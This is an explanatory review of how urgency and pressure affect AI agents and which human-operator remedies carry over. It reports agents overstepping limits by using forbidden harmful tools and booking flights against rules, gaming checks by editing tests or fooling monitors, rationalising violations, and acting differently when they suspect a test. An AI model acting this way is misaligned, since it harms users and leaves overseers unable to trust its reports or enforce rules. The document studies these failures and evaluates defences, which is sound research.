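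Lacking a clock explains only part of the agents' behavior. The researchers replaced the countdown with a fixed note on every turn, which said that the deadline was approaching and told the agent to act with urgency. Agents that received this note closed more deals than agents with the countdown. Because the note never changed, it gave no information about how much time was left, so its wording must have made the agents more willing to settle. Sensing time and responding to text about time are therefore separate abilities, and this model was much better at the second.

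GPT-5.1 could also estimate time when asked. In later tests, the researchers told agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time before each action. GPT-5.1's rate of deals rose from 1.7% to 35.7%, compared with 23.7% with a countdown. The agents knew the speaking rate and could see every message, so they could have made a rough estimate without the instruction. Repeating the total time on every turn helped much less. But the instruction to estimate time helped GPT-4.1 less than a countdown did, and it slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's rate of deals. The countdown made a statistically significant difference in only five of ten model configurations, partly because some of the others hardly ever reached a deal.

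Agents may also write about time pressure without acting on it. *GPTNT* (2026) tested pairs of agents on a cooperative bomb-disposal game and found that they often misread the game clock. Some wrote that they needed to move fast, but their behaviour did not change noticeably. An agent's remark about hurrying is therefore poor evidence that it is hurrying.

### A safe tool that always fails

Accepting a reasonable offer before time runs out is good negotiating. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) studied a more worrying response to pressure, the misuse of dangerous tools. It used 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and AI systems that copy themselves or gain power without permission. All the tools were simulated. Each scenario gave the agent a safe tool and a harmful one for the same task. The instructions forbade the harmful tool and described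 the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, with a message that the agent had not caused it.

Each run began without pressure. If the agent had not used the harmful tool after 12 turns, or gave up earlier, it received a message urging it to finish and then had up to 12 more turns. It could receive up to 12 such messages, each more pressing than the last, from senders ranging from automated systems to senior executives. Each run used one of six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent, offers of power, or weak oversight.

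Across 12 models, agents used the harmful tool in an average of 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and 46.9% by the end. The rate rose from 2.2% to 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 and from 37.1% to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced all 12, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

With time pressure alone, the average was 46.4%, ranging from 12.6% for o3 to 81.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But besides a deadline, these messages also described the consequences of delay, the urgency of the task, extra resources and closer monitoring of progress. The averages for the other five kinds of pressure ranged from 42.8% to 49.0%, so time pressure had about the same effect as the others.

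It is also unclear how much of the increase came from the messages. By the end of a run, the agent had seen the safe tool fail repeatedly and had had up to 12 extra rounds in which to misuse the other one. The score counts a single misuse at any point. Suppose the messages had no effect, and an agent that had behaved well so far had a 3.5% chance of misusing the tool in each later round. The final rate would be

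1 − 0.814 × 0.965¹² ≈ 0.47,

which is the average that the researchers found. Extra opportunities could therefore produce the whole average increase, even with a much lower risk per round than in the first.

The extra rounds alone cannot explain every model's results so easily. Gemini 2.0 Flash's misuse rate rose from 3.7% in the first round to 77.8% by the end of the run, which would require a risk of about 11.5% in every later round, three times the first-round rate. Something must have made misuse more likely as the run went on, but it could have been the messages, the failures or both. Jhaveri and colleagues found that repeated rejection made Gemma break rules more often even without a deadline.

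The timing of misuse is ambiguous too. On average across the models and kinds of pressure, 35% of misuse happened before any message and another 23% after the first and mildest one. For time pressure, the mildest setting was a deadline more than six months away, which gives no reason to rush. But GPT-4o rarely misused the tool before the first message, and over 90% of its harmful calls came immediately after a message. Researchers could separate the causes by adding a second group of agents that face the same failures but receive neutral reminders to continue, which the main comparison did not include.

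### The same obstacle with and without urgency

Jiang and Tang describe a pair of cases closer to this comparison. In their no-flight task, the traveller had to reach Tokyo by 9:00, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. When the request emphasised urgency, the agent decided to book a flight as an exception. Without that emphasis, it refused, explaining that no permitted route was available. Both versions included the 9:00 deadline, so the deadline alone did not lead to the violation. However, this is only one pair, and the urgent version also included several retries, so the agent had run into more failures.

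Their wider test covered 1,000 tasks, including travel planning, web navigation and medical advice, under low and high pressure. GPT-4o's average rule-following score fell from 0.711 under low pressure to 0.545 under high pressure, while its success rate rose from 0.609 to 0.690. A task could count as a success even if the agent broke a rule to finish it, so breaking rules could directly raise the success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule-following score fell further, from 0.692 to 0.468, and its success rate also fell.

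Jiang and Tang argue that agents under pressure move from reasoning about rules to rationalising violations. They say the agent first looks for a permitted solution. When it finds none, it starts to treat the rule as flexible and argues that the user's goal justifies an exception. They had GPT-4o rate agents' reasoning from 0, for a firm refusal, to 5, for a full argument that the goal outweighs the rule. GPT-4o itself averaged 4.6, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B averaged 1.6 and seemed more often to lose track of the rules. They conclude that better reasoning speeds up the decline in safety.

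The scores only weakly support that conclusion. Llama-3-70B scored 3.5 for rationalisation, but its rule-following fell by only 0.034, compared with 0.104 for Qwen3-8B. Acknowledging urgency also counted towards a high score, so an urgent prompt could raise the score without changing why the agent broke the rule. The ratings were fairly reliable, matching the majority of three human raters in 92% of 300 cases, but an agent may write a justification for a choice it would have made anyway.

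One proposed remedy, pressure isolation, keeps urgent language and error messages away from the model that makes the decision. In the first call, a model reads the user's request and the raw tool results, removes the emotional language and condenses the failures into a short statement of the situation. In the second call, a model plans from that summary.

| Model | High-pressure rule-following, normal agent | With pressure isolation |
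|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.545 | 0.561 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.468 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.328 | 0.354 |

Pressure isolation helped Gemini considerably and the other two models only a little. For Qwen3-32B, stating the rules prominently and repeatedly worked better, with a score of 0.409. Pressure isolation removes the urgency and the history of failures together, so we can't tell from it which one caused the violations.

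### Deadlines in a marketplace

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work that they could do honestly. In a simulated second-hand marketplace, 100 agents bought and sold goods for seven simulated days. Each of five models controlled 20 of them, and the test covered three markets. In the deadline condition, agents received extra instructions to complete three sales within five days and two purchases within three. These instructions also mentioned a $400 payment due at the end of the five days and limited what the agents could pay. Agents were told to favour actions that made progress towards a deadline, but also that this was no reason to break rules.

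Attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 under ordinary instructions to 107 with the targets and deadlines, and each of the five models made more of them. But the agents' agreed sales also rose, from 916 to 1,084, so attempts per 100 agreed sales rose much less sharply, from 7.8 to 9.9.

Some of that increase may have come from poor bookkeeping. The marketplace did not mark an item as promised, so a seller had to check its other deals to see whether the item was still free. Since a double promise involves two deals, the number of double promises could grow with the number of possible pairs of deals, and 18% more deals create about 40% more pairs. On that rough assumption, the agents would make about 99 attempts even if they were as careful as before.

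The agents did not become more careless in general either. *BazaarBench*'s closest measure of skipped checks is the number of attempts to confirm a deal too early, before inspecting the item or before its delivery date. These attempts rose from 188 to 202, but all deals involving the tested agents rose from 1,457 to 1,921, so the rate per deal fell. The share of deals that went through with a failure by one of the tested agents also fell, from 26.7% to 22.6%. The researchers ran each combination of model, market and instructions only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

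### Four explanations

An agent may read a deadline as an instruction about priorities. When a manager calls a job urgent, they usually want speed more than polish, and a helpful assistant should adjust. If agents read deadlines this way, urgent wording should change their behavior even without a clock, as it did in the negotiations. They should also follow the other requests in the same text, and in *BazaarBench* they did. When the instructions set a limit of 80% of the usual price for each kind of item, the share of purchases at or below that limit rose from 71% to 95%.

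This explanation also predicts that a clear rule about what comes first would prevent violations, but the evidence for that is less favourable. When asked separately, the models in *PropensityBench* answered in over 99% of scenarios that they were not allowed to use the harmful tool, yet they often used it. In Jiang and Tang's test, repeating the rules prominently slightly lowered GPT-4o's compliance under high pressure, from 0.545 to 0.511. A better test would explicitly tell the agent to miss the deadline if meeting it would mean breaking the rules.

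Deadlines may instead lead the agent to imitate people who are short of time. If so, it should make the same excuses they do and respond more strongly to situations that a person would find more distressing. The agent that booked a flight "as an exception" fits the first prediction.

*MemeEconomy* (2026) is relevant to the second. Agents in a simulation had to earn a target number of points, and the researchers tested three models, adding different kinds of pressure one at a time. The threat of removal from the simulation accounted for the effect. Adding a history of losing and then blame did not increase it, although both would probably make a person feel worse. The threat may already have had the maximum effect, but the result gives little support to the idea that agents act out growing distress. In *GPTNT*, agents talked about hurrying but did not hurry. Together, these results suggest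 that imitation explains agents' excuses better than their actions.

A third possibility is that agents cut corners because the scenario resembles training tasks that rewarded only finishing. If so, agents should break rules whenever the honest route fails, with or without a deadline, and the kind of pressure should matter little. *PropensityBench* fits this quite well. Much of the misuse came before any pressure, all six kinds of pressure gave similar results, and agents most often justified misuse by saying that they had to complete the task. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), agents in simulated economies broke safety rules without being asked to in 10–30% of cases, depending on the model. In one scenario, every model refused a direct request to exceed a limit, but several exceeded it when given only a financial target.

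Rewarding agents for completing tasks does not easily explain why an agent that refused to book a flight would book it when the prompt emphasised urgency, unless the training tasks contained similar language. In *PropensityBench*, o3 had the lowest rate of tool misuse even though it learned to reason through reinforcement learning (RL), and one might expect models with more RL to misuse tools more often. Its safety training may have counteracted the effect of RL.

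Finally, the agent may recognise that it is in a test. An agent that suspects a safety test may behave better than usual, while one that sees a puzzle may take a shortcut because it assumes that the only working tool is the intended solution. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) placed loopholes in three games, including Wordle, and told some models that they would be replaced if they lost. Claude and Gemini models used the loopholes less under greater stress, which the other three explanations do not predict. Perhaps the threat made the situation look more like a safety test, but the researchers do not know the reason.

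In *PropensityBench*, average misuse rose from 46.9% to 64.2% when the researchers gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names, even though the warnings stayed the same. Sehwag and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' safety training is shallow, but an alarming name also makes a test easier to recognise. Messages about weak oversight led to an average misuse rate of 48.2%, close to the rates for other kinds of pressure. If agents behaved well mainly because they thought someone was watching, these messages should have had a larger effect, unless the agents recognised them as part of a test too.

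The first explanation fits best when agents can do the work honestly, as in the negotiations and the marketplace. In those settings, urgency mostly made agents settle sooner or trade more, and rule-breaking increased modestly. When the safe route always fails, a learned habit of finishing tasks probably matters more than the deadline. *PropensityBench* cannot show how much the deadline adds to misuse, and its artificial set-up may have made misuse more or less common than in real work.

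## Which lessons from human operators carry over to agents?

To stop operators from cutting corners, employers can allow more time, schedule rest, let them halt an unsafe job, have someone else check the work, or change what they reward. Whether these remedies would also work on AI agents depends on which similarities between operators and agents matter.

### What is the comparison for?

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse divided analogies into known similarities, known differences and points not yet settled. One known similarity between operators and agents is that both can form a habit of taking shortcuts that nobody detects. A known difference is that work tires people but leaves a model's weights unchanged. It is not yet settled whether what prevents shortcuts in people will also prevent them in agents.

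Hesse also held that a good argument from analogy needs a causal link between the known similarities and the conclusion, and that the two things compared must not differ in any essential property. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid, and Hesse thought this analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) objects that which properties are essential depends on what the analogy is for. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, and suggested that pointed metal would attract lightning too. His prediction was reasonable even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal.

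Someone who only wants to predict agents' shortcuts can rely on a pattern that operators and agents share, such as skipping checks that rarely find anything. Explaining the shortcuts requires the causes to be the same, so fatigue is a poor explanation for agents. A remedy can carry over even when the causes differ, if it acts on something that operators and agents share. For example, a lock on a medicine cabinet stops both a thief and a confused patient, although they have different reasons for opening it.

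### More time and slack

Extra time helps an operator who doesn't have time for every check. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a research review, describes an experiment in which people testing software under time pressure were more efficient but less effective.

The closest remedy for an agent is a higher effort setting. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this on agents that review code. Three Claude models each reviewed 90 patches (proposed changes to a program) at low, medium and high effort. All the patches had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests.

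| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The improvement was statistically significant for Opus and Haiku but not for Sonnet. Of every 100 patches to Django (the software used in the study) that pass the usual tests, about 17 are wrong by the same stricter tests. At these rates, Opus would let through about 11 of those 17 wrong patches at low effort and seven or eight at high effort. For Opus, medium effort was nearly as good as high effort and cost 20% less.

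These rates may make the reviewers look worse than they were. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the user's request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Without those 32 patches, high effort no longer had a statistically significant benefit for any model.

More effort can therefore make agents more thorough, although in Sun and colleagues' tests it also made them look up answers more often.

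### Rest

Rest helps people recover from fatigue, but a pause does not help an agent. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) matches twelve common causes of human error with counterparts in agents. Its counterpart to fatigue is a task that needs more context than the agent can process.

The closest equivalent to rest for an agent is a context reset, which stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up its work early. Bellay and colleagues also suggest giving data-heavy subtasks to separate agents that report back to a coordinating agent. This should keep the coordinator's context short, but they did not test it. Developers should plan resets around context length and how well the particular model handles it, rather than around hours worked, which hospitals use to plan rest.

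### Authority to stop work

Some employers let any worker stop a job that looks unsafe. The worker then has an alternative to finishing the job badly or taking the blame for failing, as long as managers do not punish people for stopping.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, tested something similar on agents. They started with 103 short programming problems and 349 repairs to real software, and had a model alter the tests to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one test expected the wrong answer, such as 3 where the specification required 2. In the "conflicting" version, the correct test remained, but a second test required a different answer. For the software repairs, they confirmed that the original correct solution failed the altered tests.

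The instructions told agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software repairs but only 2.9% of the one-off short problems. Many agents edited the tests. In one task whose tests required two contradictory answers, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text, so it matched both. Agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, which would be unexpected if they cheated because the work was more than they could handle.

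Stricter instructions reduced cheating greatly on the short problems, but much less on the software repairs. Under the loosest instructions, agents had to follow the specification and pass all the tests without changing them. Under the strictest, they had to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. On short problems with such a contradiction, the strictest wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. The wording did not significantly affect how well the models did on the original, solvable problems. On software repairs with contradictory tests, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

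Although the strict instructions told agents to stop, the harness kept returning failed work for another attempt. The researchers then let agents end the session at once by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention. On the conflicting repairs, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Ending the session early also left agents fewer chances to cheat, but this probably explains little of the drop, because allowing several submissions instead of one had raised cheating only from 33% to 38% across all the models.

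The option worked much less well for Opus 4.1, and it slightly reduced performance on the original tasks. These models are also more than a year old, so developers would need to test the option on the models they use now. It is still one of the most promising remedies to carry over from human operators. It does not depend on agents fearing blame, because training that scores an admission of failure as zero could also make them reluctant to stop. Both operators and agents need a working way to stop as well as permission to use it.

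### Independent checking

A colleague who did not do the work has less reason to defend it and may notice what its author overlooked. Anthropic found a similar advantage with agents that build applications. When asked to judge their own work, the agents confidently praised it even when it was plainly mediocre. A separate evaluator also tended to be generous, but making it sceptical was much easier than making the building agent critical of its own work.

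The evaluator still needed several rounds of adjustment. At first it would find a real fault, dismiss it as unimportant, and approve the work. Its testing was also superficial. Anthropic's engineer read its records, looked for judgements that differed from his own, and rewrote its instructions. In the finished system, the evaluator clicked through the application as a user would, and work that fell below the threshold on any criterion failed.

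In one comparison, an agent working alone built a game-making program whose characters did not respond to the controls. The system with an evaluator produced a playable game but cost over 20 times as much. That system also included a planning agent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect. The effect is clearer in a later project, a music program, where the evaluator detected that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. A separate check should catch this kind of shortcut, where an agent builds something that only looks finished. The engineer also found that evaluators added little on tasks that a newer model could do reliably alone.

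Separate checkers can also be fooled. In *ImpossibleBench*, two Claude models acting as monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on software repairs. In one missed case, the agent's stated reason for its code was compatibility with older versions, and the monitor accepted it.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, expect human reviewers to have the same problem. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside the code may only confirm that the code does what the agent intended, even if the reviewer is careful and has plenty of time. One solution is to hide the explanation, as Shen and colleagues did, which is easy when the reviewer is an agent because the harness controls everything it reads.

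### Changed incentives

Zohar and Erev argue that routine safety at work depends heavily on what supervisors reward. Promising an agent a reward during a task only adds words to the prompt, because the agent's weights stay fixed. The closest equivalent for agents is to change what earns reward in training, and the strict checker for the train puzzles showed that this can work.

Users cannot usually retrain a model, but they can remove the benefit of a shortcut. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, though agents also did worse on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that drop in performance. It worked especially well for Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. However, agents could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. Employers face the same problem when they close one loophole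 and others remain.

### People and software as controllers

These remedies mostly target one worker or agent at a time. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson looks at the whole system instead. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Any controller, whether a person or a program, needs four things:

1. a goal, which includes the limits it must keep the process within;
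2. a way to act on the process;
3. feedback about what the process is doing;
4. a model of the process, which it uses to choose its actions.

A thermostat's model may contain little more than the current and desired temperatures, while an air traffic controller's is far more complex. Accidents often happen when a human or automated controller's model is wrong. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* believed that the ferry's doors were closed when he ordered it to leave. The Mars Polar Lander's software registered a landing while the spacecraft was still descending and shut down the engines.

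Misleading feedback can cause such errors. In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators tried to move a valve and a display indicated that it had moved, but the display showed only that the valve had received power. An agent's claim that all tests passed can mislead a user in the same way, because the agent can write it whether or not the tests passed.

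Several researchers have applied this approach to AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI system can be a controller and also be controlled by others. Carlucci and colleagues modelled a typical AI company in which a safety team oversees software engineers, who direct a coding agent that changes the company's code. One danger they identified is that the safety team correctly decides to shut down an agent, but its approval procedure takes so long that the agent does the damage first.

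Carlucci and colleagues also used Hollnagel's method for studying how ordinary variations in work can combine to cause harm. Over several months, a company might grant more exceptions to its rules, remove alerts that rarely find anything and leave its review rules unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision could be sensible, but together they would weaken every safeguard at once, much like the drift Rasmussen describes. The study drew on public documents, so it cannot show whether this is happening at any real company.

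Treating people and software alike may hide why each fails. Bellay and colleagues' table, for example, lists "pressure" for both, but for an agent it means putting time ahead of accuracy. A developer can't tell from the label whether a length penalty, a faulty grader or urgent wording in the prompt is responsible, and each needs a different repair. Barrett and colleagues state that their framework does not address alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Hollnagel's method assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, which would not be true of an agent that deliberately works around its checks.

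Leveson's diagrams show where pressure comes from because they continue upwards from the operator to managers, company leaders and regulators, and include the people who set budgets. Like a human operator, an agent does not set its own token price or deadline, so someone who looks only inside the agent may overlook a cause that is easier to change.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of code changes they merged each month. The company put no limit on tokens and came close to the target after ten months. But the load on each reviewer also doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The shortage was of human attention rather than tokens, and an analysis of the agents alone would have missed it.

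The reply holds for prevention at the level of an organisation. But we still need to know the cause inside an agent, because relaxing a deadline will not correct a habit that the agent learned from a faulty grader.

### Reviewers make the same trade-off

People who review agents' work are also operators who must trade efficiency against thoroughness. Developers use agents to save time, and Surfing Complexity points out that they save none if checking the code takes as long as writing it would have. Reviewers may start out sceptical, then learn where agents usually go wrong and concentrate on those places. This is a sensible use of limited time, but eventually an error will appear somewhere else. Managers may then remind everyone to be careful, which does not change the trade-off.

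Reviewers adapt to code written by AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey in which 239 people ranked eight review activities by how much time they took, with 1 taking the most. Running the code moved from an average rank of 5.98 for human-written changes to 4.91 for AI-written ones, while design and ease of maintenance moved down the ranking. The ranks are relative, so they do not show whether people spent more time on review overall.

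Fatigue also matters with agents because, even if they don't tire, they can produce enough work to tire the people who check it. One practitioner quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) felt more drained after a few hours of reading AI-generated code than after writing code for twice as long.

The human remedies apply directly to these reviewers. A company can give them more time, limit how many changes each person handles, or reward them for finding faults instead of for clearing the queue. Some companies are automating part of the work instead. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that reviews low-risk changes so that people can focus on riskier ones. Its median review took 35% less time than the median human review, although low-risk changes would probably be quicker to review anyway. The system must identify low-risk changes correctly,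 or a faulty change may reach users without anyone having looked at it.
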